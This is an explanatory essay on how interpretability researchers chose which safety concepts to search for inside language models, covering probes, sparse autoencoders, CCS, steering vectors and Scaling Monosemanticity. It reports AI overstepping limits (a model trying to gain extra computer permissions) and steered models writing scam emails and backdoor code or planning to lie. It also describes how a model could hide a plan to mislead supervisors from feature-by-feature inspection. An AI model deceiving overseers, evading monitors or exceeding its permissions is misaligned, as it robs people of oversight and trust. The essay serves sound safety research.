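# How interpretability research has chosen which safety-relevant concepts to search for

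## Why does a search inside a model need a list of concepts?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour is learned in training, not programmed line by line. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the predictions are good, but it doesn't explain what those numbers do. Interpretability research tries to explain them by studying what a model computes between its input and its output.

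Much of this work serves AI safety. A model can give answers that look fine for the wrong reasons, and a developer can't tell from the answers alone. So researchers look inside models for signs of particular things, such as deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), knowledge of biological weapons, and self-awareness. The named concepts that a research program chooses to search for are its target list.

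### Probes and contrast pairs

When a model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation, which has thousands of entries in a large model. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so that a concept can correspond to a direction in that space. Texts that contain the concept then have activations further along that direction than texts that lack it. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store concepts this way. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of methods that rely on the hypothesis, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) found much stronger support for the weak version (some concepts are directions) than for the strong one (all of them are).

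A linear probe is a simple classifier that measures how far an activation lies along a chosen direction and classifies the concept as present if the result passes a threshold. To find the direction, researchers collect contrast pairs, which are matched texts that differ in the concept of interest, and compare the activations from each side.

Suppose a toy model has activations of only two numbers. A researcher runs it on honest texts, whose activations average (1, 2), and dishonest texts, whose activations average (4, 2). Subtracting the honest average from the dishonest one gives the direction (3, 0). To score an activation, the researcher multiplies it by the direction entry by entry and adds the products. The honest average scores 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 3 and the dishonest average scores 12, so the researcher sets the threshold halfway between them, at 7.5. A new text with the activation (3,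 5) scores 3 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 9, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it as dishonest.

The 5 did not affect the score, because the direction has a zero in that position. The 5 is far from either average and might mean a lot, but a probe measures only one direction.

The direction may also be the wrong one. Suppose every dishonest text in the batch was also fiction, while every honest text was a news report. Subtraction cannot pull the two differences apart. Perhaps dishonesty shifts an activation by (0, 1) and fiction shifts it by (3, −1); together they make exactly the (3, 0) that the researcher measured. In that case the researcher has built a fiction detector. An honest short story gets a flag, and a lie in a news report scores the same as the truth. If the researcher adds honest stories and false news reports to the batch, a standard linear classifier trained on all four kinds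 of text can find a better direction, (1, 3), with a threshold of 8.5:

| Text | Activation | Score on (3, 0), threshold 7.5 | Score on (1, 3), threshold 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest news report | (1, 2) | 3, no flag | 7, no flag |
| Honest story | (4, 1) | 12, flag | 7, no flag |
| False news report | (1, 3) | 3, no flag | 10, flag |
| Dishonest story | (4, 2) | 12, flag | 10, flag |

The repair works only because somebody thought of fiction. Real texts differ in far more ways than anyone can think of, and detectors that track the wrong thing are a recurring problem in this field. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal essay on the aims of interpretability at Anthropic, gives an example from image recognition. Networks that classify photographs contain dog-head detectors, but the layer just before them has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict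 a dog head very well, so a probe on that earlier layer will find a "dog detector" where the network does not yet have one. Olah warned more generally that researchers who search for a plausible guess will usually find something that correlates with it.

Researchers have to name a concept, such as dishonesty, before they can collect honest and dishonest texts. In one technique that Bartoszcze and colleagues treat as foundational, the researcher gives the model a passage inside a prompt that asks how much of a certain concept the passage contains, and the prompt template has a blank for the concept's name. Probes therefore need a list of concepts almost by definition.

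### Dictionaries that nobody named in advance

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, look like a way out. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M$$

Here *x* is the activation, *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is a direction and each *f* is how strongly that direction is active. Training penalises the SAE for rebuilding the activation badly and for using too much total strength, so almost every *f* is zero for any given token. Researchers call the dictionary's entries features. The dictionary has far more features than the activation has numbers, because models appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

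An SAE learns features without being given a list of concepts. Researchers name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly and describing what those texts have in common, or by having another model write the description (an automated label). Some features don't fit any description, and papers that use SAEs, such as *Mood Matters* (2026), still warn about this.

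In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries, of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the model's middle layer, and reported features for deception, sycophancy and biological weapons, among others. To check a feature's label, they had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well about a thousand samples of activating text fitted the proposed meaning. For the few clear-cut features they tested this way, the strongest activations fitted well and the weak ones less so. They also used steering, which means changing a direction's strength inside the model and observing the effect on its output. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

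Those checks test whether the concept is present when the feature is active. It is harder to test whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, and Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure this at scale. For a safety monitor, the second test is at least as important, since a deception feature that misses half of all deceptions would easily pass the first.

Researchers who have a dictionary of a model's features still need a list of concepts, most plainly because the dictionary is so large. Templeton and colleagues wrote that theirs held "too many features to inspect exhaustively". At one minute each, its 34 million features would take about 567,000 hours to inspect, or 283 working years of 2,000 hours. About 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning that they never activated across a sample of ten million tokens, but the remaining 12 million or so would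 still take about a hundred years. The dictionary also covers only one layer of one model. So the researchers mostly wrote prompts about concepts that interested them and looked at which features activated. This often took only one or a few prompts per concept, whereas a probe could need its own purpose-made dataset, but the researchers still had to choose the concepts first.

Automated labels reduce how much researchers have to read, but a person or a model still has to apply some standard to decide which labels are worrying. *SAFER* (2025), for example, studied a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The researchers took the features whose activity differed most between the preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset, had GPT-4o rate how relevant each one was to safety, and kept only those with the top score of 5. The dataset and the rating question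 replaced a list of concepts, so whoever wrote them made the choices that a list would have shown openly.

The dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is likely to get its own feature only if the dictionary has something like a billion live features. Some of the most dangerous concepts may well be rare. Spending the 283 years would not reveal a concept that has no feature, but a researcher who had thought of it beforehand could at least build a probe for it.

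If two training runs produce different dictionaries, an inventory of features depends partly on the run. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes as a "bare minimum" that independent training runs should yield approximately the same dictionary, and it describes ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as falling short of older dictionary-learning methods on this criterion. A 2026 explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten lists disagreement between teams that mapped the same model as one reason enthusiasm for SAEs fell in 2024 and 2025.

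### The hope of checking everything

Some researchers hoped to do without a list of concerns. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), called this hope enumerative safety and credited it to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. The plan is to produce a complete list of a model's features, use it to explain the model's computations, and so guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceiving people.

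Olah wanted interpretability to support claims like "a model will never lie", which cover every possible input. Nobody can test every input, but a model has a limited number of features, and a complete set of them would give researchers what Olah called "a hook to enumerate over". If researchers could show that no feature or combination of features produces lying, the claim would hold for untested inputs too. Olah described the idea as vague and highly speculative, and said it depended on solving superposition and handling the scale of large models.

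In a search by name, researchers start with a danger that someone has already imagined and check whether the model has a feature for it. In an enumeration, they check every feature for danger, so they could find one that nobody had imagined. The difference is clearest when nothing turns up. A complete enumeration that found no feature for a concept would mean that the model lacks the concept, whereas a search by name might also find nothing because the dictionary is missing that feature or because the researcher wrote the wrong prompts.

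A year after Olah's essay, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had 34 million features and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a complete set. They had no estimate of the total and no way of knowing when they had reached it. They also expected that finding every feature in every layer with the methods they had would take much more computing power than training the model had.

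More computing power may not be enough, either. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay critical of this strategy, questions whether everything in a model can be reduced to discrete features. If it cannot, checking features one at a time is a doubtful way to establish safety. Templeton and colleagues give a smaller example of the problem, in which a dictionary with no feature for New York City can still represent it by activating one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Similarly, a model could represent a plan to mislead its supervisors by combining features for supervisors, waiting and keeping quiet, and an inspector checking the features separately would find each one harmless.

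### What an entry on the list can mean

Suppose a researcher reports a feature or a probe for deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding much from such a result, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". For someone reading a target list, the useful distinction is between a model that knows about a concept, one that is using it now, and one that is disposed to act on it.

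Saying that a model knows about deception means only that its activations carry information that separates deception from other things. Any model trained on novels and news will meet that standard. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that the training data is full of betrayals, flatterers and killer robots, and they did not think the mere existence of features for such things should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

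The evidence that a model is using the concept at a given point in a text is that the feature is active there, preferably along with a steering test in which changing the feature changes the output. Even then, the use can be benign. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet small-talk questions, such as how it was doing, the features that stood out included one for artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. They did not infer malicious goals from this. They suggested that a model might use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that its training made it harmless.

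To say that a model has a disposition is to make a claim about what it would do across many situations, most of which have not come up. Finding a related feature, seeing it activate or steering with it does not establish such a claim. Raising a feature for scam emails made Claude 3 Sonnet write one, which it would ordinarily refuse to do, and raising a feature for hatred and slurs produced racist abuse. Templeton and colleagues noted that the abuse did not mean the model would talk that way in normal operation, since they were forcing it to do something its training had taught it to resist. Steering does show that the model has the capability and that the feature is connected to it.

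A model's use of a concept can even reflect a disposition to avoid what the concept describes. Astral Codex Ten describes a case from the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers examined episodes in which the model took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on, and found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive. The blog's explanation is that the features were part of reasoning like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't". If that is right, an alarm triggered by the "security risk" feature would have gone off when something was restraining the model.

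## How did risk theory and ready-made test sets shape the early lists?

Interpretability researchers drew up the early target lists for language models between 2022 and early 2024, and truth was near the top from the start, partly because of a worry about training. Burns, Ye and colleagues pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that a model can learn to write falsehoods even when its training works as designed. A model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. Burns and colleagues thought that larger models would probably have the same problem, since it comes from what the training rewards.

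The other reason was that truth looked possible to find. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and Burns and colleagues expected few other things a model represents to follow this rule. So they could search for truth without telling the probe which statements were true, which would be useful for questions whose answers no human can check.

### A truth probe that never saw the answers

Burns and colleagues answered each yes-or-no question both ways, which gave them a contrast pair of one text ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". They recorded the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" activation they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they did the same on the "No" side, so that the last word would no longer separate the two groups. Then they trained a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true. They called the method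 Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Training pushed the probe to make this penalty small, averaged over all the pairs:

$$[\,p_{yes} - (1 - p_{no})\,]^2 + \min(p_{yes},\, p_{no})^2$$

The squared bracket is the consistency condition, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the penalty includes a second term that is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" A probe that gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a penalty of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has a penalty of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

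Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten public datasets, but left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of those datasets. CCS, which learns without correct answers, was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7 per cent.

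In a test more relevant to safety, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The probe seemed to read what the model knew while the model wrote something else, but this evidence comes from one model, since the wrong answers barely affected most of the others. Putting correctly answered questions before the prompt had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual format and not from the falsehoods.

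The penalty doesn't depend on which text is true, though, so a probe for any property that holds for exactly one text in each pair can do equally well. Suppose the activations also encode which answer the person asking would prefer. A probe for that property might give 0.95 to one text and 0.05 to the other, for a penalty of 0.0025, the same as an equally confident truth probe. A probe for falsehood would get the same penalty too. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues decided which end of the direction meant "true" by choosing the reading with the higher accuracy.

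Critiques of CCS followed within a year, including *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) and *Still no lie detector for language models*. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) restates the objection. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, which is the wording, and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, though it may be something else.

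Burns and colleagues hoped that a probe could show when a model was lying, for example one that had learned to play Diplomacy, a game in which players gain by lying to each other. They did not test this, because they knew of no existing evaluation setup for lying or deception. Instead, they used existing datasets of film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions, so a "true" text in their experiment could be one that correctly calls a film review positive. Other researchers have since built probes for deception.

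### The list in *Representation Engineering*

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, searched for many concepts besides truth, using a prompt template with a blank for the concept's name. They recorded the activation at the end of the prompt for many passages, subtracted the activations in pairs, and took the direction along which the differences varied most. They called this direction a reading vector, and 5 to 128 pairs were usually enough to find one. They mostly used labels only to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction corresponded to the concept.

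"Representation Engineering" treated tendencies separately from concepts. To find honesty as a tendency, the paper compared a model's activations as it made the same statements while told to pretend to be an honest person, then a dishonest one. The statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 study of lying.

Existing datasets also supplied the texts for ethics and power. The ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, has pairs of scenarios in which one is more pleasant than the other, and a separate set of morally right and wrong actions. Pan and colleagues (2023) had ranked scenarios by the amount of power in them and labelled each with its kinds of power (coercive, economic, military and seven others), building on a classification from 1959. For other entries, Zou and colleagues had a language model write the texts. The full list was as follows:

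| Entry | Where the texts came from | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Public question-answering benchmarks, or a handful of example questions | 60.7% on the TruthfulQA benchmark, against 32.3% with standard scoring |
| Honesty | Azaria and Mitchell's true statements, in honest and dishonest roles | Over 90% at telling the roles apart |
| Utility (how pleasant a situation is) | ETHICS | 81.0% |
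| Morality | ETHICS | 85.0% |
| Power | Pan and colleagues | 72.5% |
| Probability, risk and monetary value | Examples written by GPT-3.5 | 92.6% for probability, 90.7% for risk |
| Six emotions | Over 1,200 short scenarios written by GPT-4 | Adding happiness raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100% |
| Harmfulness of a request | 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions from existing collections | Over 90%, even when a jailbreak accompanied the request |
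| Bias | StereoSet, a public set of stereotyped statements | Invented patients with the disease sarcoidosis who were Black women fell from 60% to 13% |
| A single fact | Sentences about the Eiffel Tower written by the model itself | The model moved the tower to Rome |
| Dogs | A general set of instructions | The model wrote more, or less, about dogs |
| Memorised text | Famous quotations and book openings, with GPT-4 imitations | Exact recitation of quotations fell from 89.3% to 37.9% |

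TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Models averaged 32.3 per cent under standard scoring and 60.7 per cent when their answers were read from their activations, which suggests that the activations separate right answers from wrong ones better than the output does. Zou and colleagues went further than this evidence supports and read the gap as dishonesty, meaning that the models had the right answer internally and gave another. Standard scoring takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as text, and a popular misconception is likely text. Asking the models to rate how truthful each answer was raised the average to 47.2 per cent without using their activations.

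The role-playing prompts leave a similar doubt about the honesty vector. It separates a model told to be dishonest from one told to be honest, but nobody had shown that a model deceiving without being told to would look the same. Zou and colleagues did test it without such instructions. In one test, the model played a student who had got rid of the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade. The detector's signal rose when the student had a stronger reason to lie, but it also rose at phrases about the consequences of lying, such as whether a claimed grade would arouse suspicion. A student could think about those consequences and still tell the truth. Their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and they acknowledged that it may not reliably track intent.

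Zou and colleagues also tried steering. Their most effective method ran each input with an instruction to be truthful and again with one to be untruthful, then added the difference between the two sets of activations. This raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on TruthfulQA from 35.9 to 54.0 per cent. For power-seeking and immorality, they fine-tuned a small set of added weights and tested the model in 30 games from a benchmark that Pan and colleagues had also built. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model away from both lowered its power score from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, with almost no loss of game reward. Because the prompt used for this steering described a character who was "power-seeking and immoral", the two reductions amount to a single, modest result.

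A direction that detected a concept accurately did not always control the model's behaviour. For utility, a standard supervised classifier gave the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. A classifier can detect a concept well from information that the model doesn't use. The role-play method has outlasted the list. Researchers later found persona vectors by prompting a model to show a trait and then prompting it not to.

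### Seven behaviours from a questionnaire

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. They ran the model on each question twice, once followed by "A" and once by "B", and took the difference between the activations at the letter. Averaging these differences over hundreds of questions gave a steering vector for the behaviour, in this case corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. They then added the vector to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered new questions.

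They steered seven behaviours. Five came from tests that Perez and colleagues had published in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), and GPT-4 wrote the questions for the other two. The scores below are the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter chat model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 new questions:

| Behaviour | Source of the questions | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
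|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | Perez and colleagues, "Advanced AI Risk" | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | Perez and colleagues, "Advanced AI Risk" | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Myopic reward (taking less now over more later) | Perez and colleagues, "Advanced AI Risk" | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | Perez and colleagues, "Advanced AI Risk" | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
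| Sycophancy | Perez and colleagues, two sycophancy sets | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | New, written by GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | New, written by GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Adding the vector raised the score for every behaviour except sycophancy, which fell slightly. Results were less consistent when the 7-billion-parameter model wrote open-ended answers and GPT-4 rated them on a ten-point scale. The corrigibility score rose from 2.82 to 4.70, but the refusal score stayed at 4.62, and the score for coordinating with other AIs rose whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector.

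Panickssery and colleagues also used the vectors as detectors, by measuring how closely the activation at each word matched them. In one example, the model says it would rather have a larger cake later than "just a small one now". The activations at the quoted words match the myopic-reward vector, even though the model is rejecting the short-sighted choice.

Many later lists borrowed these behaviours from Perez and colleagues. *CRiskEval* (2024), a Chinese risk benchmark modelled partly on their collection, describes it as a set of yes-or-no questions that AI systems wrote and then checked for relevance. The questions test whether a model leans towards behaviour that helps or harms people, and they also cover hobbies and personality traits. The collection may have been so broad because adding another behaviour takes little work when a model writes the questions.

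The part on advanced AI risk is narrower. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which still uses it, describes questions about self-preservation, willingness to accept changes to training objectives, and related behaviours. These match a well-known argument about how people could lose control of an AI, which holds that a system is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, nobody changes the goal, and other AIs help. The match suggests that this part of the collection came from the argument rather than from observed model behaviour. The questions measure what a model says it would do. *The Hot Mess of AI* uses only the human-written questions, for quality, as Panickssery and colleagues had done.

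Later work has made the steering results look less general. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that a steering vector's effect varied widely across inputs, and that spurious biases explained much of this variation for some concepts. How well a concept could be steered depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) confirmed this on 36 datasets. It also found that vectors made from the same examples with different prompt formats worked about equally well, even though their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07. Two nearly perpendicular directions can therefore have the same label and steer the model about equally well, which makes it hard to call either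 one the model's representation of a concept such as corrigibility.

Researchers cannot yet predict from a behaviour's description whether steering will work on it, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls such prediction a long-term aspiration. Researchers have split sycophancy into several kinds. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), for example, studies only the case in which a model drops a correct answer after the user disagrees.

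### The argument for deception and power-seeking

Deception and power-seeking were on the lists before anyone had good evidence of them in ordinary use. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he thought they belonged there. A model learns its behaviour in training, so it could develop an ability to deceive people or an inclination to seek power without anyone intending it, which does not happen in ordinary software. Behavioural tests have some use but are unreliable for detecting these traits, because a deceptive model would behave well in the test. Amodei compared this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Researchers would therefore need to look inside the model.

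He knew of no solid evidence that models had a general intent to deceive in order to gain power. Experiments had shown that models can lie when researchers guide their training in a somewhat artificial way, and some models had done things that looked vaguely like cheating on a test. Beyond that, there were only "vague theoretical arguments", which some people found thoroughly compelling and others laughably unconvincing, and he sympathised with both groups. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of conclusive evidence.

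This is awkward for a target list, because the search is justified by a danger that the search itself is supposed to provide evidence of. It also makes detectors hard to check. Without a confirmed case of a model that learned to deceive its developers in ordinary training, researchers test deception detectors on role-play or questionnaires and hope that real deception looks similar. If a detector then finds nothing in a model, the model may be honest, or the test material may have been too unlike real deception.

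Amodei's long-run aim was a "brain scan" of a finished model that would probably catch a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He also wanted it to identify the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses, and elsewhere in the essay he added knowledge that could help people make weapons. He warned developers against training directly on such a scan. The scan is useful because it checks the model independently of training, and developers would learn much less from it if the model had learned to pass it.

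### Theory or available data?

The early lists could have followed theories of AI risk or the datasets already available, and both explanations fit most of the entries. Zou and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for their search. They attached a sheet on existential risk to their paper and claimed progress on deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. But they also had a labelled dataset for power, so that entry fits both explanations. Telling the two apart requires cases where risk theory and the available datasets would have led to different choices.

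In most cases, the available datasets shaped the early lists more than risk theory did. Burns and colleagues wanted to detect lying but had no test set for it, so they used quiz answers and film reviews. Zou and colleagues named deceptive alignment as the danger, but no collection of deceptively aligned models existed, so they used a model told to pretend. For bias, they had data on gender, profession, race and religion, and concentrated on race because that part of the dataset was better made. Some entries, such as dogs and the location of the Eiffel Tower, had no basis in theories of AI takeover and were included because they made easy demonstrations.

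When no dataset existed for a concept, however, researchers could sometimes have a language model write one. GPT-4 wrote the questions on hallucination and refusal for Panickssery and colleagues and the emotional scenarios for Zou and colleagues, so by 2023 researchers could get a dataset for a concept once they could describe it in a prompt. The kind of deception that worried Burns and colleagues is harder to produce this way. A language model can easily write a story in which an AI lies, but a probe for lying needs activations from a model that is itself lying.

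The datasets weren't independent of the theory either. Five of the people who built the power scenarios, including Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*. Hendrycks led the work on ETHICS, and his co-authors included Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS. These researchers had ready-made test sets partly because they had built them earlier, out of concern about how AI systems would behave.

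Risk theory mostly determined which concepts got a dataset, and the dataset determined what each concept meant in the experiment. In Zou and colleagues' reading vector, "power" means the amount of power in a described scene, on a scale that dates from 1959, whereas the risk argument concerns an AI that tries to acquire power. In Panickssery and colleagues' work, "survival instinct" means a preference for one answer letter over another in multiple-choice questions about self-preservation. A reader who sees only the names on the list is likely to assume that the researchers searched for what the theory describes.

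Risk theory and ready-made test sets have since moved closer together. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write multiple-choice questions from documents about AI risk. The questions cover deception, loss of control, power-seeking and self-preservation, several of which the instructions had named as examples. Researchers who choose target concepts from this test set for convenience are therefore also drawing on risk theory.

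## How were safety features picked from dictionaries of millions?

Researchers who have a dictionary of a model's features still have to find the few that matter for safety among millions. The best-known attempt is Templeton and colleagues' May 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. Eight of the paper's 26 authors searched for these features, and an appendix lists 90 features under 11 headings, from bias and misinformation to weapons of mass destruction.

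The researchers counted a feature as safety-relevant if it had a plausible connection to a way AI systems may cause harm. This standard is loose because someone only has to read a feature's label and examples and find the connection believable. It also doesn't specify where to look, so the list depended heavily on which prompts the eight researchers thought to try.

### How the search worked

Mostly, they gave the model a single prompt about a concept and looked at which features were most active on a particular word. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for:

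- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

All five make sense, and a researcher still has to decide which one is the concept. Automated labels made this much faster.

Often the most active features related to punctuation, grammar or particular words in the prompt. To exclude these, Templeton and colleagues used sets of prompts that shared a concept, and kept only the features that were active on every prompt in the set and inactive on "negative" prompts that lacked the concept. Suppose a researcher wants a feature for lying and writes "The spy lied to her boss" and "The boy lied about his homework", with "The boy did his homework" as the negative prompt. A feature for spies fails because it is inactive on the second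 sentence, and a feature for the past tense fails because it is active on the negative prompt. A feature for lying passes, but so might a feature for people about to get into trouble. The researcher would have to think of that possibility and write another negative prompt to exclude it.

Researchers sometimes had Claude 3 models write the prompts used to find features, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. This gives more variety than a researcher is likely to produce alone, but the examples are still stories about deceptive AIs, so a feature that is active on all of them may represent the genre rather than deception itself.

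In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers fitted a linear classifier to the features' activity on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code, which led them to a feature for unsafe code. The dataset was adapted from research on sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears). The researchers also looked at features whose directions had high cosine similarity to those of features that already interested them. This can turn up concepts that nobody wrote a prompt for, but only ones close to a concept already searched for with a prompt.

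The last method, attribution, starts from the model's output. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and attribution estimates how much each feature contributes to the gap between the scores of two tokens:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \,(g \cdot d_i)$$

As before, *f* is how strongly the feature is active and *d* is its direction. The gradient *g* measures how sensitive the gap is to small changes in each entry of the activation. If a feature's strength is 4 and *g · d* is 0.5, its attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so turning the feature off should shrink the gap by about 2.

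Templeton and colleagues compared how well a feature's activity and its attribution, an estimate of its effect on the model's output, predicted its real effect. They measured the real effect by turning off each active feature in turn. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects but was only the 70th most active. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. Over this prompt and one other, the correlation with the real effect was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activity. They described the basketball example as somewhat cherry-picked, but the gap is large. It matters for their whole list of safety features because they mainly searched by looking at the most active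 features. Those features show what a text is about, but many may have little influence on what the model writes next.

The researchers also used attribution to find a safety feature. They asked the model how to synthesise methamphetamine, began its reply with "I", and looked for the feature that contributed most to the next word being "cannot". They found a general feature for harm, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. In this case a harm feature was helping the model to refuse, much as the security-risk features in Claude Mythos Preview seem to have restrained that model.

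### What they found

Steering produces the results that persuade most readers. In the table below, steering strength is a multiple of the feature's highest activity on the dictionary's training text.

| Family | Feature | Strength | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Security vulnerabilities | 5 | Wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a string and never freed the memory |
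| Code | Backdoors | Not stated | Wrote a backdoor that opened a port and sent the user's input to it |
| Code | Errors | Not stated | Claimed that correct code would fail |
| Bias | Awareness of gender bias in jobs | 5 | Said that a sentence about a nurse typically continues with "she", and explained the stereotype |
| Bias | Hatred and slurs | 20 | Switched between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
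| Sycophancy | Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Deception | Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Dangerous content | Scam emails | 10 | Wrote an email asking for a transfer of $1,000,000 |

Without steering, the model wrote the C program correctly, used both "he" and "she" for the nurse, and told the user that the saying about the roses was old.

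These strengths are far outside the normal range. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to push a feature beyond any value it had reached by itself to see anything interesting, and that at about 100 times the maximum the model tended to repeat one token forever. They suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, while in ordinary text several related features would be active together. The experiments are good evidence of the direction in which a feature pushes the model, but they can't show how much the feature contributes without intervention.

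The code features were also active on images, even though the dictionaries were trained only on text. The feature for unsafe code was active on photographs of people bypassing security measures, and the one for backdoors was active on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Templeton and colleagues found this encouraging but very preliminary. If a feature covers both discussions of a danger and actual cases of it, a dictionary trained on discussions might also detect the danger itself.

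For bias, "Scaling Monosemanticity" left the more hateful examples out of its main text because they were so offensive. It instead discussed a feature for texts that point out gender disparities in jobs. This feature is hard to classify because strengthening it made the model both follow the stereotype and comment on it. A monitor that flagged it would therefore catch people who complain about bias as well as people who show it.

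The sycophancy family had three features: one for "yeah, me too" expressions of empathy, one for flattery and one for sarcastic praise. The texts that most activate the flattery feature include lines addressed to emperors and evil lords. The usual worry is instead that a model agrees with a user who is wrong. The steering test connects flattery to that worry, because the model left out a correction it would otherwise have made.

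The names of the deception and power-seeking features came partly from the theory of AI risk. "Treacherous turn", for example, is a term for an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The feature with that name in the main text is most active on passages about ordinary betrayal, such as a company that introduces advertising once it dominates its market, or a prosecutor who breaks a promise after getting a confession. The appendix labels the same feature "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which fits the passages better. The feature for biding time and hiding strength is active on passages about armies waiting for the right moment and characters planning revenge, and the one for influence and manipulation is active on advice about staying in a boss's favor.

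The names aren't exactly wrong. The evidence is that the feature covers betrayal among people, and a model planning a treacherous turn might well use it too, but that is a guess.

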